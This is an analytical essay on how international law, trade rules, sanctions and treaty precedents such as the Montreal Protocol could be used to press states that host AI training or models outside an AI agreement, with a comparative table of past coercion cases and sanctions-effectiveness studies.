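States have some duties towards each other even without a treaty. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible in 1949, because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had warned nobody. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew about such acts, but the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because outsiders could not easily collect direct evidence.

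Under the due diligence standard, a state must do what it reasonably can with the means it has, and it is not automatically liable if harm occurs anyway. A state that does not know who rents the chips in its data centres has therefore not obviously breached the standard. Other governments can weaken that excuse by telling it what they know.

The duty's extension to cyberattacks comes closest to covering AI. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of international lawyers at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, applies the duty to cyber operations that cause serious harm in another country. Most of the group did not think a state had to monitor its networks in advance. Coco and Dias (2021), in *Cyber Due Diligence*, argue that several overlapping duties already require states to prevent and stop online harm. Some governments disagree; New Zealand, for example,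 has said it is not yet convinced that a binding duty specific to cyberspace exists.

No international court has applied the duty to AI. It would most clearly apply to a government that does nothing when it knows a gang is using a model on a local server to attack foreign hospitals. Training a powerful model is a harder case because training alone violates nobody's rights abroad. Anyone who wanted to restrict training would have to borrow from environmental law, which requires states to take care to prevent significant cross-border harm.

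In July 2025 the World Court said in an advisory opinion on climate change that this duty also applies to states that have not joined a treaty. A non-party that cooperates as fully as the treaty's members may be meeting its duty, but one that does not has to show that its own policies are good enough. If courts took the same approach to AI, a host state outside an agreement would have to justify its safety policy, though the agreement's exact limits would not bind it. It is far from certain that courts would do so, because environmental law draws on decades of cases and a well-studied harm, which AI lacks.

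The UN Security Council can go further, because its binding orders prevail over other treaties. When Libya asked the World Court in 1992 to protect it from pressure over the Lockerbie suspects, the Court refused for that reason. The Council has also used this power to impose general rules. In September 2001, when only a handful of states had ratified the treaty against terrorist financing, the Council ordered all states in resolution 1373 to make such financing a crime and deny terrorists safe haven. In resolution 1540 of 2004, it ordered them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups, partly by controlling exports of related technology.

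Security Council Resolution 1540 might already cover some AI models. Its definition of related materials includes technology on national control lists that could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a government put a model that helps design pathogens on its list, it could argue that other states also had to keep the model from terrorists. The argument is untested, and it would not cover a state's own use of the model. A new resolution on AI in general could pass only if none of the five permanent members vetoed it, and the United States opposes global rules.

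### Refusing trade and interfering

The *Nicaragua* judgment also addresses how much economic pressure a state may use. The United States had armed rebels against Nicaragua's government, mined its harbours, ended economic aid, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and, in May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. The Court said that a state unlawfully intervenes when it uses coercion on matters that another state may decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. It found that arming the rebels broke this rule but the economic measures did not, because a state need not keep trading with another unless it has promised to. However, the embargo broke such a promise, which the United States had made in a 1956 treaty with Nicaragua.

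A government that has not promised to sell chips to a host state can stop selling them. Lawyers call this kind of unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. It requires no prior offence by the target, so a government can use it against a state that has only declined to sign an AI agreement.

A countermeasure is a normally illegal act, such as suspending a treaty, that a state may take only in response to another state's illegal act. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must first ask the other to stop and, except in urgent cases, offer to negotiate. The countermeasure must be proportionate, must aim to bring the other state back into compliance, and must end when that state complies. It may not involve force. Staying outside an AI agreement is not illegal, so it cannot justify a countermeasure, but a state's failure to stop an attack that it knows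 is coming from a data centre on its territory might. The Commission left open whether states not harmed by an illegal act may also take countermeasures.

Even a state with a legitimate grievance may not enter another state's territory to deal with the problem on its own. Three weeks after the Corfu explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence. The Court held Albania responsible for the deaths, but it also ruled unanimously that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty.

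A host state can also pass a blocking statute, like the EU's law against obeying certain American sanctions. In December 2021, in a case between Iran's Bank Melli and a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, the EU's highest court ruled that a company may not end a contract to obey those sanctions without the European Commission's permission. National courts must, however, check that the consequences for the company are not disproportionate. China introduced its own blocking rules the same year. Malaysia could forbid its data centres to answer American questions about their customers, but the data centres might then lose their chip suppliers.

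### The security exception in trade law

Most states belong to the World Trade Organization. Its main agreement on goods, the GATT, generally prohibits members from banning exports to one another or treating one member's goods worse than another's. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) warns that export controls on advanced chips could break these rules against discrimination. She notes that trade agreements contain exceptions, including one for national security.

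Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on goods crossing from Ukraine, a WTO panel rejected the United States' decades-old argument that each government could judge for itself whether the article applied. The panel said it could decide whether an emergency existed, but that a government then had wide freedom in choosing its response. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine were plainly in crisis.

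In 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' claim that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium and its labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong. The Hong Kong panel said an emergency, as the security exception uses the term, meant a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states. A ban on chip exports to Brazil merely because it had not joined an AI agreement would probably fail that test. A government might have a stronger case under another part of the exception, which covers goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, since armed forces also use AI chips.

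A powerful state faces little practical risk. The United States rejected the 2022 rulings and appealed to a body that has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. Even a final ruling only lets the winner retaliate. Barrett (2008) recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the United States dropped illegal steel tariffs in 2003 after the EU threatened tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit. Few small host states buy enough from the United States to make a similar threat.

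### What the ozone treaty forbade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best working example of a treaty that restricts trade with states that have not joined it. It phases out CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. These chemicals do the same harm wherever they escape, so cuts in member countries would achieve little if factories moved to countries outside the treaty.

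The original Montreal Protocol, in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. At first only developing-country members had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties, but the amended *Article 4* extended that ban to all members. The table combines both versions with the account in *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

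| Trade with non-parties | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The main CFCs and halons (fire-extinguishing chemicals) | No imports from 1990 and no exports from 1993 | Both bans took effect |
| Products containing them, such as refrigerators and aerosols | No imports once members had agreed a list | The list took effect in May 1992, and members had a year to apply it |
| Products made with them but not containing them, such as electronics | A ban if members found it feasible | Members dropped the idea in 1993 |
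| Technology for making or using them | Members discourage exports and give no new subsidies for them | Remained in the treaty |

A non-party could escape the trade bans if it met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it. This exemption made the treaty easier to defend under trade law, because the bans then depended on what a state did about the chemicals as well as on whether it had signed. According to the OECD, no government had formally challenged such a ban at the WTO as of 1997.

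The treaty also gave exporting members a reason to persuade their customers to join. From 1993, a member's exports of the chemicals to non-parties counted as its own consumption, so selling to a non-party used up part of the member's allowance.

### The trade threat and the fund

Few developing countries apart from Mexico joined the Montreal Protocol at first, even though it gave them ten extra years to meet its limits and its import ban began in January 1990. China and India said they would join only if rich countries helped to pay. In June 1990 the members met in London and agreed to create a fund of up to $240 million over three years. China and India then signalled that they would join, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). The treaty then had 57 members. Another 17 countries had joined by the next meeting, as UNEP's *Report of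 the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records.

China ratified the Montreal Protocol in 1991, and South Korea and India joined in 1992. By 1997 the treaty had 163 members, and the 24 states outside it had a combined population of about 120 million and did not produce or use significant amounts of the chemicals it controlled. UNEP's *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009) reports that Timor-Leste made membership universal, at 196 parties, on 16 September 2009.

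Barrett, an economist, thinks the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty were the main reason countries joined and complied. In his view, an agreement on a shared global problem has to attract members, make them comply and require deep cuts, all at once. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change failed partly because countries had to impose its main penalty on themselves. A country that exceeded its limit had to cut more later, but it could demand a generous later limit or break that one too. Under the ozone treaty, other countries imposed the penalty. Outsiders had reason to believe they would, because a trade ban benefited those countries by keeping production from moving to non-parties.

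He says that the restrictions "have not been imposed" and that the threat was enough. That can't be literally true, since starting in 1990, members had to ban imports of the chemicals. He may mean that no important producer stayed out long enough to lose much trade.

South Korea is his best evidence. Its factories made 52 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1990, up from 36 per cent a year before, and it could probably have made all of them. It also expected switching away from them to cost far more than the fund would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and many electronics makers cleaned circuit boards with CFCs. If the treaty's members had banned products made with the chemicals, South Korea could have lost its main markets. It joined in 1992 in response to this threat, although the ban could not have been enforced properly. The members dropped it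 a year later because experts had advised that detecting the tiny traces left in products would cost more than it was worth, and that some products would show no trace at all.

China's decision gives more support to the view that the fund mattered. Zhao and Ortolano interviewed Chinese officials about it for *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. The planning commission opposed joining because it feared that membership would hurt economic growth. The ministry responsible for refrigerators wanted to join because China would otherwise lose export markets. The ministries eventually agreed that China should stay out until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help. Trade gave China a reason to join, but the government insisted on receiving money and got it. According to the OECD, rich countries set aside $80 million of the fund's first $240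 million for China and India.

The OECD thought it impossible to separate the effects of the fund and the import ban, but suggested that the fund came first. It brought in China and India, which left such a small market outside that almost everyone else had to follow. I find this more convincing than Barrett's emphasis on trade, because the import ban alone attracted few developing countries in its first months, and membership grew quickly after the London deal. The fund also worked partly as a threat, since a country that stayed out got nothing from it.

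Both methods would be harder to use in an AI agreement. Chip sales to a non-party are easy to ban, and a ban would keep large training runs from moving there, much as the ozone treaty kept factories from moving to non-parties. But CFC makers were well placed to sell the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market, whereas Nvidia would have nothing else to sell to a country it could not supply with chips and would lobby for exemptions. The threat of a ban also weakens as more countries learn to make good chips, and Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate the supply is ending. South Korea joined the ozone treaty even though it could soon have made the chemicals itself, because it still needed foreign buyers for its electronics. A state with its own chips might similarly give in to a threat against its AI exports.

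### What AI proposals would do to outsiders

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. Its experts would check whether a country enforced agreed safety standards on its companies, somewhat as the UN's aviation agency audits how governments supervise airlines. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could stop exporting chips to that jurisdiction.

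Stopping chip exports would be lawful under the *Nicaragua* judgment, though a WTO member could challenge it. The import ban might be easier to defend, because the GATT has a separate exception for measures that protect life and health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. In 2001 the WTO's appeal judges accepted an American ban on shrimp caught in ways that killed sea turtles, after the United States had begun to recognise other countries' own methods of protecting them. Certification could meet a similar test if it was open to any country that met the standard, whether or not it had joined the agreement. Enforcing the ban would be much harder, because a car designed with an uncertified model looks like any other car. The same difficulty defeated the ban on products made with CFCs.

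*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a smaller group with the United States and its allies at its core. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and jointly stop non-members from undercutting them, mainly by controlling chip exports. The export controls resemble the ozone treaty's trade threat, and the benefit-sharing is something like its fund. This proposal is the closest to existing practice, since the United States already licenses chip exports country by country. Its weakest point in law is again the WTO rules, because members would be discriminating between trading partners without any emergency in their relations with them.

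Ansari describes another proposal that depends on chips, a "Secure Chips Agreement" by the researcher Haydn Belfield, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing dangerous training runs with export controls, quotas on chip production and chips that stop at a set number of operations. A quota would affect non-parties without singling them out, because fewer chips would exist for anyone to buy. An outsider would therefore have a weaker complaint against a quota agreed among the producing states than against a ban on sales to it alone.

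In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (two standard servers) under monitoring. If any state, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, the members would normally begin with sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers or destroy its data centres.

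The members could lawfully impose many of the sanctions, but they can't authorise one another to attack a state that never agreed to the treaty. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's permission, and it prevails over any other treaty. The Council might give that permission if the United States and China both supported the coalition and Russia, Britain and France did not veto it. The draft would then rest on the same power the Council used against Libya and the Taliban.

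*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers already deter one another from a bid for AI dominance without a treaty, because each could sabotage a rival's project. A state might start with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

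Most of these steps would be illegal against a state that had broken no obligation. International law has no general ban on spying, but wrecking a data centre's cooling from abroad would at least violate the host's sovereignty, and bombing the centre would be a use of force. Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in June 1981, saying that Iraq meant to build nuclear weapons there, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

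A state that commits sabotage could plead necessity, a narrow defence for breaking a rule when a state has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of this defence to justify abandoning a dam project, because the environmental danger was too uncertain and not imminent. A government that feared a model still in training would face the same objection, and necessity could not excuse a bombing. Deterrence may work even if it is illegal, but a small state could not deter anyone in return, so for it the arrangement would amount to a threat from the great powers.

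### Rules made by chip producers

Small states can object that all these schemes let the countries that make chips or chipmaking machines set the rules. Kenya's government would have to accept limits it had not written or lose access to technology it can't make. Aaronson thinks governments promoting their own AI may make it harder for poorer countries to develop systems that suit their needs. Barrett raises a similar objection to harsh trade penalties in climate policy. He asks who should decide what a country ought to do and how to punish it, and warns that using blunt trade restrictions to enforce an unfair agreement could start a trade war.

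Defenders can reply that chip producers already make the rules. Malaysia had no vote on the American rule of November 2026, and an agreement could give it one. The ozone treaty also began as a bargain among rich countries, with little input from developing ones, but it became fairer when poorer members got later deadlines and money for the cost of switching. They also hold seven of the fourteen seats on the committee that runs the treaty's fund, where any vote needs two-thirds of each side to pass. People in small states would also suffer from a disaster caused by AI, so they have an interest in rules that work.

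The reply is right that an agreement could be fairer than American licences, but it omits how the ozone treaty became fair. Rich countries paid because China and India could have undone the rich countries' cuts by making more refrigerators. China's use of the main chemicals almost doubled between 1986 and 1994, despite the treaty. Smaller countries benefited from a fund that China and India had forced rich countries to create. China is the country best able to undo an AI agreement from outside, but it makes its own chips and might prefer to write the rules with Washington rather than bargain on Kenya's behalf.

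## What the cases have in common and where they differ

China and India joined the ozone treaty mainly because of money, and South Korea joined partly because of a trade threat. Outsiders also combined threats and rewards in many of the other cases, with less consistent results. The table compares these cases. In the last row, the pressure was on a company rather than its host state.

| Host and years | Who pressed, and for what | What the host could lose or gain | Could it comply? | Other patron or supplier | Result | Where the actor went |
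|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 1992–99 | UN Security Council: hand over two bombing suspects | Flights, assets, oil equipment; relief and assurances | Yes | African and Arab support grew | Handover after seven years | Trial in the Netherlands |
| Sudan, 1996 | Council: extradite three suspects. US, Egypt, Saudi Arabia: stop sheltering bin Laden | Travel, a threatened flight ban; better relations | Disputed for the three; yes for bin Laden | Limited | Three never produced; bin Laden left | Afghanistan |
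| Afghanistan, 1999–2001 | Council and US: hand over bin Laden | Flights, funds, finally power; no firm offer | Probably | Pakistan | Refusal | Pakistan, after the invasion |
| Pakistan, 2018–22 | FATF: prosecute militant leaders, tighten financial rules | Foreign finance; removal from the grey list | Yes | China, Turkey and Malaysia reportedly prevented blacklisting | Several leaders convicted | Prison; Azhar's whereabouts disputed |
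| Cambodia, 2025–26 | China, US, South Korea: close scam compounds | Frozen property, foreign goodwill | Yes | China, which was also pressing | Chen Zhi handed over, many sites raided | Flats, guesthouses, vehicles |
| Myanmar (Kokang), 2023–24 | China: hand over scam bosses | Territory, to a rebel offensive | Partly | None that helped | Most scam operations closed | Myawaddy and Cambodia |
| Myanmar (Myawaddy), 2025–26 | Thailand and China: close compounds | Electricity, fuel, internet | Militias could, junta mostly couldn't | Generators, satellites | Thousands freed, scams continued | Other militia land |
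| Russia (AllOfMP3), 2006–07 | US: close a music site | WTO membership | Yes | None for WTO entry | Site closed | Similar site, same owners |
| Russia (REvil), 2021–22 | US: arrest ransomware gangs | Goodwill during talks on Ukraine | Yes | Not needed | One round of arrests | Prison, then release for some |
| Russia (web hosts), 2025–26 | Western governments: stop serving criminals | Very little | Yes | Russian carriers | No comparable closure at their request | New names and owners |
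| UAE, 2007 | US: control re-exports | Faster American exports | Partly | Other exporters | A law, weakly enforced at first | Many traders stayed |
| UAE (G42), 2023–24 | US: drop Chinese suppliers | Chips, investment from Microsoft | Yes | Huawei, with too few good chips | Agreed to remove Huawei equipment | China fund reportedly moved to a related firm |
| Malaysia and Singapore, 2025–26 | US: limit Chinese use of chips | Chip supplies | Singapore mostly, Malaysia partly | Huawei, in small volumes | Promised cooperation, so far untested | Not yet known |
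| United States (Grok), 2026 | Three Asian states: better safeguards at X and xAI | The companies' access to three markets | The companies could | The US government opposed foreign rules | Promises, partly kept | Stayed online elsewhere |

These cases are well known because they were dramatic or recent. Cases in which a government quietly granted or refused a diplomat's request probably left little public record. Larger samples are therefore a useful check on any pattern in the table.

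### How often economic pressure works

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) made the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed. They studied 174 cases from 1914 to 2000, which gave 204 observations because some cases had several targets, goals or phases. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 for how far the government imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a partly achieved goal to which the sanctions made a modest contribution (3 × 3) was enough. By this standard, sanctions succeeded 34 per cent of the time.

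In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) had already re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had claimed among 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or used, and no other explanation for the concession was more credible. Only five cases met this test, a success rate of about 4 per cent of the 115. Of the other 35, he judged that force had decided the outcome in 18, the target had made no meaningful concession in eight, six were trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge.

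His recount also depends on judgement. He attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, while many historians give more weight to American pressure on the pound. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, challenged his criticism, and he replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

Some successes in the table would fail Pape's test. Kokang would fail because rebels took it by force, and AllOfMP3 would fail because Pape classes threats over copyright as trade wars. Libya's handover of the suspects would probably pass, since the sanctions came first and nobody was threatening to invade in 1999.

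Both counts leave out many threats that worked before anyone imposed a sanction. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes a dataset, TIES, that includes them. TIES defines sanctions as limits that one or more states place on economic relations with another state to persuade it to change its policies. Of its 1,412 cases, 845 involved imposed sanctions and 567 only threats. The success rate ranges from 27 to 56 per cent, depending on whether a negotiated settlement counts as a success and how the researchers treat cases with no known outcome. Nearly half the cases are purely trade disputes, which Pape would exclude.

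If settlements count as successes, 262 of the 576 successes came at the threat stage. Threats succeeded in 46 per cent of the cases that never went beyond a threat, and imposed sanctions succeeded in 37 per cent (314 of 845). This comparison makes threats look more effective than they are, because a threat that failed and led to sanctions is counted under imposed sanctions. Success at the threat stage can also mean very little. The UAE avoided the American list in 2007 with a draft law, and TIES counts even partial compliance as success.

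*The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer dataset of 1,547 sanctions cases from 1950 to 2023 and uses it to study Russia's trade. Lost trade is a cost to the target, but it does not show that the target's government changed its policy.

### Testing the conditions

Outsiders can easily check a narrow demand. They could see whether two Libyans had landed in the Netherlands, but not whether Cambodia had closed every scam compound. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions with modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded 51 per cent of the time. Sanctions with more ambitious goals succeeded 21 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of goal.

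Afghanistan fits this condition worst. The Security Council asked the Taliban for one man, and Mullah Omar lost power without handing him over. Pakistan completed two plans with a total of 34 items, each of which FATF assessed separately. So a long list of demands can work if outsiders can check each item, but even a narrow demand can fail if the host expects to lose too much by accepting it.

Pressure also seems to work better when the target depends on the side applying it. G42 changed course because no Chinese company could replace Nvidia, whereas Russian web hosts could still use Russian networks. In the data from Hufbauer and colleagues, excluding the exceptionally costly sanctions on Iraq, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of its national output, and failed ones 1.6 per cent. Cases in which another major power helped the target lasted more than 13 years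 on average, compared with under six years for the rest. That may be partly because a long dispute gives a rival more time to step in.

*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested 18 possible causes of sanctions success on an earlier version of TIES. It ran a statistical model for each of the 262,143 combinations of these factors to see which results held regardless of the other factors included. Only severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution were reliably linked to success, both for threats and for imposed sanctions. The target's trade dependence was weakly linked to the success of imposed sanctions and not clearly linked to the success of threats. A host may trade heavily with the United States but care little about the particular goods that Washington withholds.

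Russia's arrest of REvil members fits this condition least well. Russia did not depend much on the United States, but it wanted something from Washington the month it made the arrests.

American chip controls partly test whether one country can apply enough pressure alone. According to Elliott's *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, sanctions that the United States imposed by itself succeeded in only 10 of 52 cases between 1970 and 2000. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the success rate of most targeted sanctions at about 20 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for conventional ones. Chip controls may do better than these records suggest, because the targets of earlier sanctions could often buy elsewhere, while few countries can yet replace Nvidia's chips in large numbers.

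The host government must also be able to enforce what it promises. In a book reviewed by English (2019) in *Triadic Coercion*, Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili study 70 years of conflict among Israel, non-state groups and the Arab states on Israel's borders. They examine "triadic coercion", a military version of pressure on host states in which one state threatens or strikes another to make it act against a non-state group it shelters or assists. They conclude that this pressure can succeed only against a strong regime, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern author illuminates an evolving feature of the international security landscape*.

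Strength here means political cohesion and working institutions. A divided government may not agree to confront an armed group, and one without reliable forces can't carry out the decision. Bombing such a host may leave it even less able to act. South Asian Voices' *Analyzing Triadic Coercion in South Asia* applies the argument to Indian pressure on Bhutan and Pakistan. It also stresses the strength of the host regime, though it calls for a fuller study. Bhutan is a small country, but in December 2003 its army drove Indian rebels out of their camps there.

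Kokang fits this condition least well, because most of the scam operations there closed while Myanmar's junta was losing the region to rebels. Strong states also don't always cooperate, and web hosts in Russia have benefited from its lack of cooperation.

Hosts also seem more willing to act if they gain from it. Libya got its sanctions suspended, Pakistan left the grey list and G42 received Microsoft's investment. *International Economic Sanctions* (2025), a review, lists three factors that make sanctions effective, including a credible commitment to lift them after compliance. The statistical evidence for added rewards is weaker. Bapat and colleagues found that such rewards tended to help threats succeed but had no clear effect once sanctions were in force. They suggest that good offers may settle the easier disputes early and leave the harder ones for sanctions.

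Malaysia fits this condition least well. It introduced export permits for AI chips in 2025, but the United States put it on a list of risky destinations anyway. Malaysia still promised to comply, mainly to avoid a loss.

Outsiders made no firm offer in the two clearest refusals in the table, the Taliban's over bin Laden and Russia's over its web hosts. This may be the table's most useful pattern, but it rests on only two cases. Outsiders may also have made no firm offer because they thought one would fail or would reward an enemy.

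The last condition, that the actor has few places to go, mainly determines whether the host's compliance reduces the danger. If the actor can easily go elsewhere, the host may even be more likely to comply. Sudan fits this condition worst. It could satisfy outsiders by sending bin Laden away, without the embarrassment of surrendering him to an enemy, but the danger moved with him.

### A small hub that depends on American chips

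Malaysia and Singapore meet most of the conditions for restricting large training runs. Both need American chips, have working governments and could get chips more easily by cooperating. The demand would have to be one that can be checked, such as requiring operators to report any customer that uses more than a set amount of computing power for training. Customers might move to another hub, so the same rule would have to apply in all the hubs they would be likely to choose.

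The same pressure would work less well against a company that runs already trained models. The host state could close a named provider, as Russia closed AllOfMP3, but the owners could reopen under another name on two rented servers. A government that counts large clusters might never notice those servers. Outsiders would need the host's police to track the owners and the model as well as the original company.

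### A rich investor state

The UAE has more to offer in return and can wait longer. But it still depends on American chips and operators for training, and it is on good terms with Washington. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases where relations had been cordial, against 19 per cent where they had been hostile. Military force or the threat of it accompanied seven of the nine successes against hostile targets.

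Friendship can also make the United States reluctant to press a friendly state. An administration that wants Emirati investment and military help may accept weak promises about training. Staged deliveries would help, since the UAE would keep any chips it had already received. Each delivery would depend on checks of how the operator had used the previous one.

A model host in such a state could be a government company or a supplier to the security services. Closing it would then require officials to act against their own project. Foreign customers or an American operator might agree to withdraw, but a state that mainly wants the model for its own use can keep a copy and run it on chips it already owns.

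### A territory without effective government

Few investors would put a large training cluster in a militia-held area. If someone tried to build one there, outsiders would probably achieve more by pressing its suppliers than by pressing a government that does not control the land, as was the case around Myawaddy.

A small model host could survive there. A diesel generator can supply the roughly 22 kilowatts that sixteen H100 chips and their cooling would need, and a satellite dish could connect the servers to customers. Punishing the recognised government would repeat the mistake Pearlman and Atzili describe. Outsiders could instead ask the satellite company to disconnect the site, or offer the armed group something in return for closing it. But the operators could still carry the model away on a disk, and a group that earned money from them might prefer to protect them.

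### A power with its own chips

China meets few of the conditions for restricting training. It can enforce its own decisions, but it depends little on outsiders. Outsiders can raise its costs, but *International Economic Sanctions* warns that gradual escalation and weak enforcement give targets time to adapt. Chinese companies have used the years since the first American chip controls to develop replacements.

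Threats alone are unlikely to persuade China to limit training, because it could see a limit on its most powerful models as a permanent military disadvantage. An agreement on training would therefore have to offer China something it wanted, probably including the same limits on the United States. Each side would also need a way to check that the other was complying.

China is more likely to act against a model host if the host also harms people in China, as the Kokang gangs did. A foreign request to act against a model that attacks only foreigners would appeal less to China. Even if China agreed, private copies of the model would remain.

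The United States is in a similar position. As with Grok, a small state can often block a service in its own market but can rarely make a large power shut it down at home.

### Where AI differs from people and money

Libya met the demand to hand over the suspects once they arrived in the Netherlands, and it could not easily take them back. A limit on training has no such end point, because the host has to refrain from large runs every month and outsiders have to keep checking. Pakistan's repeated reviews are a better guide to such a limit than Libya's single handover, though Pakistan also shows how much pressure can fade once a state leaves the list.

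A training site is easier to restrict than a person in one respect, because nobody can move a building full of chips across a border overnight. But its customers can leave and take their data and partly trained models with them. The host can then claim to have closed the project while the same company continues training elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the company as well as the building.

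Money and hosted models can both cross borders quickly. But freezing a bank balance stops its owner from spending it, while seizing one copy of a model doesn't affect the other copies. Dollar payments also usually need an American bank's cooperation, whereas someone who already has a model's parameters can run them on private machines without further permission.
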